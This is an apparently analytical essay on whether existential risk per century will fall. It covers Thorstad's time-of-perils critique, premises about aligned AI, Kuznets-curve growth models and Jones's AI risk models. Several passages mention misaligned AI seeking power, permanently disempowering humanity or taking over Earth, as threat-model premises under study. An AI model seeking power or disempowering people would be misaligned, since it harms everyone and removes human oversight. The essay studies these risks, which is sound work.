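Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect the risk to fall. They believe it is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. On the face of it, this is a reason to expect the risk to rise. Their argument also requires the risk to fall by a factor of 200 or 2,000, from 20% per century to 0.1% or 0.01%.

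Sagan and Ord hope that growing wisdom will end the time of perils. Thorstad objects that neither explains what this wisdom would consist of or why it should increase so dramatically. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds that reasonable but considers such trends much too modest to end the perils.

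Ord's version is more ambitious because he attributes virtues to humanity as a whole, which might become more patient or more united even if the average person does not. Thorstad tests this on two of the virtues. A united humanity would weigh a catastrophe by its effect on everyone, whereas a national government cares mainly about its own citizens. But China and India each already contain over 15% of the world's people, and if a country with at least 5% joined a single world actor, the population represented would grow at most twentyfold. Thorstad concludes that existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to that country's government. Even if the risk fell in the same proportion, it would go from 20% to 1% per century, and in his table a cut in risk is worth no more than 1.6v when the post-peril risk is 1%.

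Some governments have appointed commissioners or convened citizens' assemblies to represent future generations. Thorstad doubts that these measures could make governments patient enough, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity seems to leave out unity's main benefit. It counts only the stronger motive to pay for safety. Unity would also remove some of the danger itself, since wars and arms races require rivals, and a race between rivals is one of the main reasons people expect hasty decisions about AI. Nobody knows how much of the 20% would disappear, but the limit based on population shares doesn't apply to this reduction.

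Settling other planets, Sagan's other remedy, would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century. The larger risks in his estimates come from AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine able to take over the whole Earth would fail against a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but they won't exist for millennia, too late to help in a short time of perils. Thorstad is also unconvinced by the existential risk Kuznets curve, an economic argument that richer societies will eventually spend enough on safety to bring the risk down.

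In the 2022 version, Thorstad called the hypothesis probably false. In the later version, he found the arguments for it inconclusive, which is closer to what he has shown. Wisdom might reduce the risk 200-fold even if nobody has explained how, but without an explanation we should not rely on it.

### Aligned AI as the way out

Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says in a footnote that this raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to treat in the paper. His criticism therefore applies to reaching safety without AI, while many of the people most worried about AI expect to reach it, if at all, with AI's help.

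Some proponents of the time-of-perils model argue that misaligned AI is the largest source of risk today. If developers succeed in building very capable AI that is aligned, it will not be a threat, and it can contain the other threats. It could detect engineered diseases early, enforce treaties and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival system. It could also help people settle space. On this view, the same technology causes the high risk and later ends it, so the perils could be severe but brief.

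David Bernard broke this argument into 18 premises in a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities. He targets the strong conclusion that reducing existential risk, especially from AI, is overwhelmingly more valuable than any other cause.

| What the argument needs | Premises |
|---|---|
| High risk now (1–6) | People can build capable AI that plans and acts for itself; they have strong incentives to deploy it; aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned systems go into use and seek power; some of those permanently disempower humanity; other risks are substantial but do not end humanity first |
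| AI removes the risk (7–11) | Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks; it eliminates the risk from misaligned AI; it stays aligned indefinitely; no bad actors ever control AI that simply follows its developers' intentions; no unknown risks remain |
| A large and good future (12–16) | Aligned AI produces a great deal of value; human lives are good; animals' lives are not too bad; digital minds matter and their lives are not too bad; humanity meets no aliens |
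| A suitable moral theory (17–18) | The value of a world is the sum of the value in it; future lives count for nearly as much as present ones |

Only premises 7 to 11 bear directly on whether the hazard will fall. Humanity could be safe even if premises 12 to 18 were all false. If some of the first five premises are false, AI may be less dangerous than people fear.

Several of the five premises about safety are very demanding. Bernard doubts that even a powerful AI could prevent a supervolcano or a gamma-ray burst, and he thinks wars between great powers may be harder to prevent than natural disasters. Defence against engineered diseases might require more surveillance than people would accept. Alignment must also last, but an AI's goals could drift over successive versions, or somebody could corrupt them. Nobody can check whether unforeseen dangers have been dealt with.

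Bernard calculates that if each of the 18 premises independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. He offers these figures only as an illustration and rightly warns against taking them seriously, since he describes the premises as placeholders and not all of them need to be true.

If the five premises about safety each have a 75% probability and are independent, the chance that all five are true is 24%. But they are not independent. Bernard points out that an AI that can solve the other existential risks is also more likely to be able to stop misaligned AI. If the premises were either all true or all false, the chance would be 75%, so with positive correlation the same individual probabilities are compatible with anything from 24% to 75%. The correct method is to multiply the probabilities of each premise given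 that the earlier ones are true. People who assign 75% to each claim in a long list often forget to condition on the earlier claims, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

Some premises are also worded more strongly than the argument requires. A bad actor could control a powerful AI for a while without causing an existential catastrophe. The argument also doesn't require the hazard to reach zero, so an AI that halved the danger from supervolcanoes would be useful. Bernard nevertheless considers it reasonable to give the strong version of the argument a low probability, possibly below 1%. That seems a fair estimate of the chance that all 18 claims are true, but it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance that the time of perils will end.

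### Shulman's robust state

Carl Shulman gave a much more confident answer in a reply to Thorstad, quoted in *Duration of the time of perils*. He thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. In his view, wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would defeat biological threats. Advanced technology would shield neutral countries from a nuclear winter, and local production would allow an economy to recover from disruption. Space settlements would add protection, and aligned AI would block misaligned AI. Advanced technology could also make policies extremely stable, for instance through AI police that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

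Much of this list doesn't depend on AI taking charge, so it offers more routes to safety than Bernard's premises do. But these are only possibilities, and the last one is dangerous because the policing that could keep a treaty in force for billions of years could also keep a dictatorship in power for as long. A world locked into such a regime would, by definition, already have suffered an existential catastrophe, and the hazard afterwards would be close to zero only because there was little left to lose.

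Shulman also argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires well over 99% confidence that civilisation will not reach a robust state. He reasons that if civilisation has a better than even chance of reaching one, its life expectancy is at least half what it would be if success were certain, which is hardly a difference on a logarithmic scale.

Using a best guess of the post-peril risk greatly understates the average length of the future, because nearly all the value comes from the possibility that the risk is very low. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% per century. The future is worth 99v in the first case and 9,999v in the second, an average of 5,049v. Averaging the two risks first, to 0.505%, gives only 197v.

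Thorstad replies to such arguments that the exact form of the hypothesis matters. Risk might fall very low but still rise sharply from time to time, as new technologies appear or reckless leaders take power. If risk is normally 0.01% per century but 20% in one century out of every fifty, the expected future shrinks from about 10,000 centuries to roughly 200. He also argues that, without some special argument, we should not expect a quantity that has risen recently to drop almost to zero and stay there forever.

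Shulman seems to be right that a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to make the future very valuable on average. But we can infer little from this about the total risk. If the chance of ever reaching lasting safety is 50%, the chance of an eventual existential catastrophe is at least about 50%.

Another objection to assuming a constant risk is that survival is evidence of low risk. Suppose that half of all possible worlds face a 20% risk in every century, half face 0.1%, and nobody can tell which kind they live in. The average risk in the first century is about 10%. After ten centuries, only 11% of the dangerous worlds remain, against 99% of the safe ones, and the average risk among the survivors is about 2%. The estimated risk falls fivefold although no world has become safer. A forecast of declining risk may therefore partly reflect uncertainty about the present risk rather than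 an expectation that the world will become safer.

### Centuries or transitions

In the discussion below *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's *Three mistakes*, a defender of the time-of-perils view raised a more basic doubt about counting risk by century, comparing humanity to a sailor. The sailor could fall overboard at random, which is a state risk, or while putting up the sail, which is a transition risk because the sail only has to go up once. If AI is like the sail, much of the risk that people estimate for this century comes from the chance that the transition to advanced AI will be attempted this century.

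In his numerical example, putting up the sail carries a 50% risk, and the boat is otherwise perfectly safe. Nobody knows when the attempt will come. It didn't happen in the past century, so by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, there is a one in three chance that it will happen in the next. The risk for the next century is therefore one in six. If the attempt still hasn't happened by then, the chance that it happens in the following century is one in four, then one in five, and so on. A hundred centuries from now, the risk in any one century is about 0.01%, as estimated today.

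In this example the total risk is 50%, and the other half of the possible futures go on indefinitely. If the risk instead stayed constant at one in six per century, the Simple Model would value the whole future at only five centuries. Yet the risk per century in the example declines so gradually that no single century marks the end of the perils. The example is easier to describe as one dangerous transition at an unknown date, with even odds of survival.

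A sceptic replied that the invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, but the weapons have remained a threat ever since, and that threat rises and falls with international politics. The sceptic saw no reason why later technologies should be different, and thought that state risk had only grown since early humanity. Calling AI a transition does not show that the risk afterwards will be low.

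The defender accepted this about nuclear weapons, but held that most of the risk from AI comes from the transition. (Another participant thought that nuclear risk might also look like a transition risk over a longer period, judging by estimates of the area that nuclear weapons could destroy.) He then argued more generally that the future is unlikely to be very long unless humanity can reach some arrangement of society that would keep the risk very low. If such an arrangement is possible, people will probably put considerable effort into finding it, so there is a real chance that they will get there. His belief that such arrangements exist rests partly on the example of error-correcting codes, which keep information intact even when some of the parts that carry it fail.

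The sceptic asked why the outcome should be all or nothing, when society might settle at a risk of 1%. The defender agreed that this was possible and that the future would then not be very large. But he said that anyone who cares about very large futures should ask whether humanity has any chance of reaching a safer state, even if it probably won't. He also conceded that a gradual decline in state risk would have the same effect as a single transition. He defended his wording only as more natural when the date of the danger is unknown.

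In the notation of Gan's model, the two disagreed about s(c), the state hazard, at high capability. The sailor's example assumes this hazard is zero. If the boat still carried a 1% risk per century after the sail was up, those who survived the attempt could expect about 99 more centuries instead of an unlimited future. Nuclear weapons show that a technology can leave a lasting hazard. They are weaker evidence about AI, because an aligned AI, unlike a bomb, might help guard against others of its kind.

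## Risk that depends on the level of technology reached

If all existential risk is state risk, the hazard in any year depends only on how far technology has advanced. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with this case in the December 2024 text of *Existential Risk and Growth* and conclude that speeding up technology would then either make humanity's long-run survival more likely or make no difference.

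They write A for the level of technology, δ for the hazard rate and X for the cumulative hazard, which are c, h and H here. They assume that h depends only on c and is always positive, and that c keeps rising and eventually passes every level. The hazard at a given level is the net effect of everything known at that level. Knowing how to engineer a pathogen raises it, while knowing how to detect new diseases and make vaccines lowers it, so h can rise over some ranges of c and fall over others.

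### Faster passage through the same levels

Acceleration shortens the time spent at each level without changing the hazard at that level, so the cumulative hazard H falls. In the three-stage example, suppose AI passes through the early and brief stages twice as fast. The hazard then reaches 20% per year after five years instead of ten, but the cumulative hazard of those two stages falls from 0.30 to 0.15. If the settled stage is unchanged, the total risk falls from 29.5% to 18.1%.

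The extreme case is a leap, in which technology jumps to a higher level and then continues along its old path from there. A leap removes a section of the hazard curve and moves everything after it to an earlier date. If the hazard is rising at the time, people living through the leap see the yearly risk go up and may reasonably think the leap was a mistake. In this model, they would be wrong to think it lowered humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely.

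They could still be right about their own lifetimes, since a leap in technology can raise the risk over the next few decades. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

A temporary lead is different from an acceleration. Suppose a company releases a powerful system a year early, and every later system still arrives on its original date. The world then spends an extra year at the higher level and one year less at the lower level. H rises if the higher level is more dangerous than the lower one, and falls if it is safer.

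If H is infinite, a temporary acceleration can't change the chance of surviving forever, because that chance is zero either way. A permanent acceleration can sometimes raise it above zero by making H finite. For example, suppose h is inversely proportional to c. If c grows in proportion to time, h falls as 1/t and H is infinite. If c instead grows as the square of time, h falls as 1/t² and H is finite.

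Even when catastrophe is certain, its date can depend on how fast technology advances. If technology stays at a level where the hazard is 0.01% a year, humanity survives for 10,000 years on average. Rapid growth towards a permanent hazard of 1% a year would reduce that to about a century. Someone who thinks H is infinite whatever people do therefore has a good reason to prefer slow growth.

Freezing technology permanently makes eventual catastrophe certain if any hazard remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

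### How wealth could bring the hazard down

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect more advanced technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has raised the hazard until now, anyone who speeds it up for the sake of survival does so in "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. Their reason to expect a reversal is economic. As countries industrialise, pollution often rises and then falls once people are rich enough to value clean air more than extra goods. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, and an existential risk Kuznets curve would have the same shape.

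In their model, c is the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for such things as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous processes. The hazard rate is

h = a × c^α × x^β

where a is a constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. They also assume that β is greater than α, which means that people could lower the hazard by keeping their consumption at its present level and spending all further growth on safety. Finally, β is above 1, so the first sacrifices reduce the hazard more than later ones do.

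A planner who discounts the future chooses x at every date. The planner's choice depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^γ. Once it is worth giving anything up for safety, the best choice of x satisfies

(cx)^(1−γ) = β × h × V

where V is the expected value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of a small proportional increase in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the hazard it adds. While people are poor, the benefit is larger even at x = 1, so they consume everything they can and the hazard rises with technology. Later they have more to lose and less use for extra goods. They start to give up consumption, and the hazard falls.

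How far it falls depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks towards zero while V approaches a ceiling. The two sides can stay equal only if h also shrinks towards zero. It does so exponentially, which makes H finite.
- If γ is exactly 1, the benefit stays constant while V grows in proportion to time. The hazard then falls only as 1/t, so H is infinite.
- If γ is below 1, the benefit and V eventually grow at the same rate. The hazard settles at a constant level above zero, and H is again infinite.

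Survival is therefore possible only if γ exceeds 1. If γ is 1 or lower, people never get close to having enough, so they will always accept some more danger for more consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic estimates of γ above 1 and use 1.5. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner doesn't need to care much about distant generations.

Policy of this kind strengthens the case for acceleration. With faster growth, people become rich enough to want safety sooner, and the prospect of a better future makes present sacrifices more worthwhile. Greater patience has a similar effect. In the model, lowering the discount rate by a given proportion does about as much for safety as raising the level of technology by the same proportion.

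### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation in which technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%, α = 1 and β = 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and its 75th year represents the present. The simulated hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern, and it peaks at nearly 0.18% around 2049. In this simulation, the probability of surviving from now on without a human-made catastrophe is about 65%.

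These figures are illustrative. The authors chose the constants to produce a hazard of 0.1% today and, for clarity, a peak about 25 years from now. In the simulation, people give up nothing for existential safety until the peak, which the authors call potentially unappealing. They show that safety spending could begin earlier under a different hazard function without changing the long-run results.

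A survival probability of 65% corresponds to H = 0.43. Only about 8% of that falls before the peak, and the rest builds up during the slow decline afterwards. The hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, which halves it about every 170 years. It reaches 0.1% per century, a level that Thorstad uses for a safe future, about 1,200 years after the peak. This time of perils is mild but very long, and it requires large sacrifices. By 2249, people consume only about 8% of what they could, although that is still more than seven times what they consume today.

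The paper then considers a ten-year leap in technology today, which multiplies c by 1.22. The leap removes the next ten years from the hazard curve, so H falls by 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or 0.011, and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the hazard rate by 2.6% at every date would raise the chance of survival by the same amount. Over the next 15 years, however, the leap raises the risk of catastrophe from 1.7% to 2.1%, because the world goes through those years at more dangerous levels of technology.

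Growth also has to be fast enough for survival to remain possible. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, the hazard would still fall, but H would be finite only if

k > (β + γ − 1) ÷ ((β − α)(γ − 1))

With the simulation's values, k must exceed 5. (The 2024 text prints α − β in the denominator, which would make the bound negative. The derivation gives β − α.)

### Objections to the Kuznets curve

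Aschenbrenner first proposed the curve in a 2019 draft, and an early version of the joint paper came out as a working paper in 2020. The early model had separate consumption and safety sectors, each with its own workers and technology. The hazard rose with output of consumption goods and fell with output of safety goods. If consumption raised the hazard much more strongly than safety output lowered it, catastrophe could be unavoidable.

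Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time-of-perils hypothesis, but he doubts that it works. He objects that consumption is the wrong source of danger. Burning more fuel warms the climate, but people who think existential risk is high worry mostly about AI and engineered pathogens, which come from advances in technology. Technology could not simply replace consumption in the equations, because both sectors use technology as an input, and a proof about outputs need not hold for inputs.

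He also doubts that moving workers and research into safety can always make people safe. For example, no amount of labour could stop a large asteroid with today's technology. Research into deflecting asteroids might help, but someone could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth. Some of those most worried about existential risk oppose developing it for that reason.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that governments may not act as the planner would, so they may not adopt the best policy even if it would end the time of perils. Existential safety is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whoever pays, so each country would prefer others to pay. Voters and politicians also neglect the distant future for reasons that a discount rate doesn't capture, such as short election cycles.

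Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticising the earlier model and that they believe the new one withstands his criticism. This seems right for the objection about consumption, since the hazard now rises directly with technology. It is less convincing for the asteroid example, because the new model assumes what Thorstad doubts, that β is greater than α and so enough spending on safety can always outweigh the danger added by new technology. If the assumption is false, Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would destroy civilisation in another way.

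They largely concede the objection about policy. They write that if policy is not optimal, the benefit of acceleration may shrink or even reverse, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal. Critics of the early version pointed out that a single planner for the whole world would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. Arsenals exist because governments are rivals, and the model leaves out this rivalry.

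The chance of survival depends heavily on the size of this omission. Suppose the planner in the simulation counts only a twentieth of what a catastrophe would destroy, as a government might if it cared only about its own 5% of the world's people. Serious spending on safety then starts about a century later, the hazard peaks at around 1.6% a year, and the chance of survival drops from 65% to roughly 2%. The hazard still rises and then falls, but a catastrophe would most likely happen before it fell far enough. A Kuznets curve is therefore not very reassuring without some estimate of how high and how late its peak will be.

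Another objection is that the early results depended heavily on convenient assumptions. For instance, the strengths of the two effects on the hazard stayed constant forever. If advanced AI later made safety work much more effective, a forecast based on today's values could wrongly conclude that catastrophe was unavoidable. People might also switch to safer kinds of consumption or misjudge how dangerous their technology is. The path of the hazard probably depends on which technologies arrive first, and no smooth function of total output can represent that.

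The more modest conclusions are less affected by these changes. Richer people have reason to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive, and a fairly simple model can produce a time of perils without a long list of separate predictions. Neither conclusion implies that the hazard will fall fast enough.

### When safety improves on its own calendar

The acceleration result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and give an example in which it fails. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while a separate set of policies and tools makes it safer as the years pass, however fast technology moves:

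h = c(t) ÷ (1 + t)²

If technology grows as c(t) = (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). The sum of the hazard rate over all future time, H, is 1 ÷ (1 − k) if k is below 1 and infinite if k is 1 or above. Speeding up technology from a k below 1 to a k above 1 therefore makes H infinite and reduces the chance of survival to zero.

| Growth of technology (k) | H | Chance of surviving forever |
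|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

Acceleration does harm well before H becomes infinite. The result about stagnation also reverses, since freezing technology at its starting level is now the safest of these paths. The hazard falls even when technology is frozen, because safety doesn't depend on technology.

Much of the case for slowing AI assumes that people would use the extra months to reduce the risk. Supporters of a slowdown expect researchers to learn how to control powerful systems, and governments to pass laws and negotiate treaties. Without such work, a slowdown would only prolong exposure to the risk.

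Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at a given capability level, but the world reaches that level sooner, with less safety work done. The accumulated hazard at that level rises if the lost time would have more than halved the hazard rate. Faster progress therefore probably reduces the hazard at levels a few months away, where little safety work is lost, but it can increase the hazard at levels years away, even if safety improves slowly.

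In Gan's scenario, safety research at its usual pace halves the hazard at any given level about every eight months. If AI covered the 18-month path in nine months, it would reach the final level nine months early. The state hazard rate there would be about 2.2 times as high but would last half as long, so slightly more hazard would accumulate. Most of the scenario's risk falls near the end of the path, where the lost research time has the largest effect.

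Gan also considers a one-year pause at the start of the path, where the hazard is so low that waiting adds only 0.018 to H. The knowledge gained during the pause lowers the hazard over the rest of the path from 1.386 to 0.493, and the total risk falls from 75% to 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%, a figure he took from the AI Futures Project, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work this well.

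In Gan's equation, with the full-speed risk held at 75%, the pause becomes harmful only if a month of research removes less than 0.17% of later hazard, about a fiftieth of the 8.3% that he assumes. The threshold is this low because an early pause has little downside. But the result also depends on computing power not growing during the pause and on lessons from weaker systems still applying to much stronger ones. If those lessons don't apply, even an early pause may achieve nothing.

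Safety progress probably depends on both how much time has passed and the level of technology. Researchers can't fully test a system that doesn't exist yet, and Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that better models have made safety research much more productive in recent years. If better AI improved safety quickly and reliably enough, the hazard would again depend only on the level reached, and acceleration would lower H. But legislation and diplomacy still move at roughly the speed of the people involved, so speeding up AI alone isn't the balanced acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result covers.

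### The 2025 revision

In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimizes total risk and conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk. They contrast this with earlier studies that treated stagnation as perfectly safe, which would be true only if no dangerous technology existed yet. They also now list faster technological solutions, alongside the Kuznets curve, as a way growth can lower risk.

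The 2024 version mostly asked whether acceleration raises or lowers risk. There may instead be a best growth rate, beyond which further acceleration does harm. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the revision on how this can happen. If doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles their hazard per year, the safest growth rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. The claim that it stays above zero must depend on technology or wealth making the world safer, because in the paper's own counterexample the safest path is a complete freeze.

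A temporary pause could make survival more likely, although 2PM concludes from the revision that pausing merely increases exposure to existing danger. The proof that stagnation ends in catastrophe applies to a permanent halt, and a temporary pause adds only a limited amount of risk. In the 2024 simulation, halting technology for ten years at today's hazard would add 0.01 to H and lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. The pause would increase the chance of survival overall if people used those ten years to reduce all later hazard by more than about 2.3%.

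## Risk that comes with each new advance

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results concern the danger of having a technology, but the danger may instead lie in acquiring it. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care, and he considers it unreasonable to be at all confident that the urn contains no black balls.

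His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard didn't know that when he thought of the chain reaction in 1933. In the alternative history, the discovery is over in a day, but the world then stays vulnerable until someone finds a protection. That waiting period is a state risk. If no protection is possible and the secret is bound to spread, the catastrophe dates from the discovery, and all the risk belongs to that one step. (Bostrom's threshold for devastation is also lower than existential catastrophe. The death of 15% of the world's people would count.)

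The economist Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2016, turns a similar worry into what he calls a "Russian roulette" model. In each period, people choose whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fixed proportion, g, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills them. If they stop, consumption stays where it is and they face no risk. Research is worth the risk roughly as long as

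g > π ÷ (1 − π) × v

where v is the value of one period of life divided by what a person consumes in it. If research raises consumption by 2% and carries a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, people should continue until v reaches about 20.

Whether v ever gets that high depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 or more, v keeps rising as people get richer, and at some point they should stop research and keep what they have. If γ is below 1, v settles at a constant level, and research may always be worth the risk. In an earlier draft, Jones (2010) considers the case where the disaster is extinction. In that case, a society that never stops research destroys itself with probability one, while a society that stops in time can last indefinitely.

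### How speed affects the risk of each step

The roulette model contains nothing about haste. A given discovery is equally dangerous whether people make it in 2030 or in 2060. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a more general hazard function, which without safety policy is

h = k × c^a × (dc/dt)^z

Here k is a constant, a determines how the hazard changes with the capability level, and z determines how strongly it responds to the speed of progress. Dividing by the speed gives the hazard per capability step, and adding that up over all levels gives

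H = ∫ k × c^a × (dc/dt)^(z−1) dc

Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate at each capability level by 2^z and halves the time spent at that level, so it multiplies H by 2^(z−1). Suppose H = 0.10 for crossing some range of capability at the present speed, which is a cumulative risk of 9.5%.

| z | Hazard rate at double speed | H at double speed | Risk at double speed | Risk at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
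| 0 | Unchanged | 0.05 | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1 | Twice as high | 0.10 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | Four times as high | 0.20 | 18.1% | 4.9% |

Going faster lowers total risk when z = 0, because all the risk is then state risk. When z = 2, going faster raises total risk, because the added danger at each step outweighs the benefit of spending less time at risk.

When z = 1, the hazard per step is k × c^a at any speed, so risk can be counted exactly by capability alone. For any other value of z, the hazard of a step also depends on how fast the world takes it.

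Choosing a different capability index changes a but not z, because doubling the speed of progress on one index doubles it on every other. Whether faster progress raises the total risk therefore doesn't depend on which index is used.

A transition can also combine several kinds of risk. If half of the 0.10 in the example is state risk and the other half has z = 2, doubling the speed gives H = 0.025 + 0.10 = 0.125. Halving the speed gives the same total, so the present speed, with H = 0.10, is the safest. If the state risk is 0.08 and the other part 0.02, the safest speed is twice the present one, with H = 0.08. Because the two parts respond to speed in opposite ways, the safest growth rate can be finite but above zero in the 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

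### Stopping and slowing down

If standing still is perfectly safe and z is above zero, a permanent halt is the safest path, but slowing down may still increase the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that a world that halts avoids the later levels and their risks, while slowing down only changes how much the world risks at each level, because it still reaches all of them.

Suppose that ten advances lie ahead, one a year, each with a hazard of 0.10. The total hazard is H = 1, which gives a cumulative risk of 63%. Stopping for good after three advances reduces the risk to 26%. Taking all ten at half the speed leaves it at 63% if z = 1, lowers it to 39% if z = 2, and raises it to 76% if z = 0.5. If z = 0.5, slowing further to one advance a century would raise H to 10 and make catastrophe almost certain within the next thousand years, whereas halting before the first advance would avoid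 the risk entirely.

With z = 0.5, half speed raises the risk of the whole transition, but people living through the slowdown might not notice because the risk per year and per decade both fall. The yearly hazard drops from 0.10 to about 0.07, and the risk over the next decade drops from 63% to 51%, because the world takes only five of the ten steps in that time.

Jones's 2010 draft has the same structure. It makes the mortality rate proportional to growth, which is the case z = 1, although Jones introduces it as a paper about speed limits, in which society can drive slowly and safely or fast and recklessly. A generation that grows half as fast faces half the risk but makes half the progress, so its children must take the remaining steps to get equally far. Caution improves the long-run odds of survival in his model only because, when γ is 1 or more, growth eventually slows to zero and the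 world never takes the steps beyond that point.

When all the risk comes from new advances, a temporary pause does not directly change the total hazard H, because the hazard is zero during the pause and the same steps follow afterwards. Any safety work done during the pause that helps even slightly therefore lowers H. If there is also state risk, waiting adds hazard, so a pause lowers H only if the safety work removes more hazard than the waiting adds.

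### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, working paper 2023, journal article 2024) applies the roulette model to AI. In the model, running advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. People choose how long to run it. When they stop, they keep the level of consumption they have reached and the risk ends.

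The best time to stop running the AI is when v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, reaches g ÷ h. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If the hazard rate is 1% a year, g ÷ h is 10, and people should run the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. In the table, the results for 1% are Jones's own, and those for 0.5% follow from his formula.

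| γ | Running time at 1% a year | Growth in consumption | Cumulative risk | Running time at 0.5% a year | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | 140 years | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | 11 years | 5% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | 5.7 years | 3% |

At a risk of 2% a year, nobody in the table should run the AI, because g ÷ h is only 5 and a year of life is worth more than that. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%, so the results illustrate how the decision works and are not advice about actual AI. Under the same rule, poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, because they gain more from extra consumption.

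Halving the yearly risk increases the total risk in every row, because people respond to a safer AI by running it for much longer, which adds more risk than the improvement removes. For γ = 2, the total does fall again if the AI becomes safe enough, to 2.6% at a yearly risk of 0.1%. If people decide how far to go by looking at the yearly risk, a fall in it is therefore weak evidence that the total has fallen.

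Jones states the risk per year, but in his model it is also a constant risk per proportional step. At 10% growth, consumption doubles about every seven years, so a hazard of 1% a year is the same thing as a 6.7% risk per doubling. In the general formula, constant growth makes dc/dt equal to g × c, and the hazard rate becomes

h = k × g^z × c^(a+z)

This stays constant over time if a = −z. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat Jones's model as the case a = −1 and z = 1, which gives h = k × g and

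H = k × ln(final c ÷ initial c)

With k = 0.1, a 55-fold increase in consumption gives H = 0.40, whether it takes 40 years or 20.

A constant yearly risk at one growth rate could not by itself show that z is 1, because any other z with a = −z would produce the same path. The reason to choose 1 is that calendar time plays no real part in the model. Jones describes the running time as the intensity with which people use the AI, and has all the growth and risk occur at once.

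The logarithm has no upper limit, so endless growth makes catastrophe certain unless later advances become safer quickly enough. Past advances seem instead to have become more dangerous over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant rate, anyone who thinks the yearly hazard has risen must also think that each proportional advance has become more dangerous.

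### What longer lives would be worth

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk of extinction that people take when they adopt AI. The percentages below are therefore total risks, and each is the highest at which adoption would still be worthwhile.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
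|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

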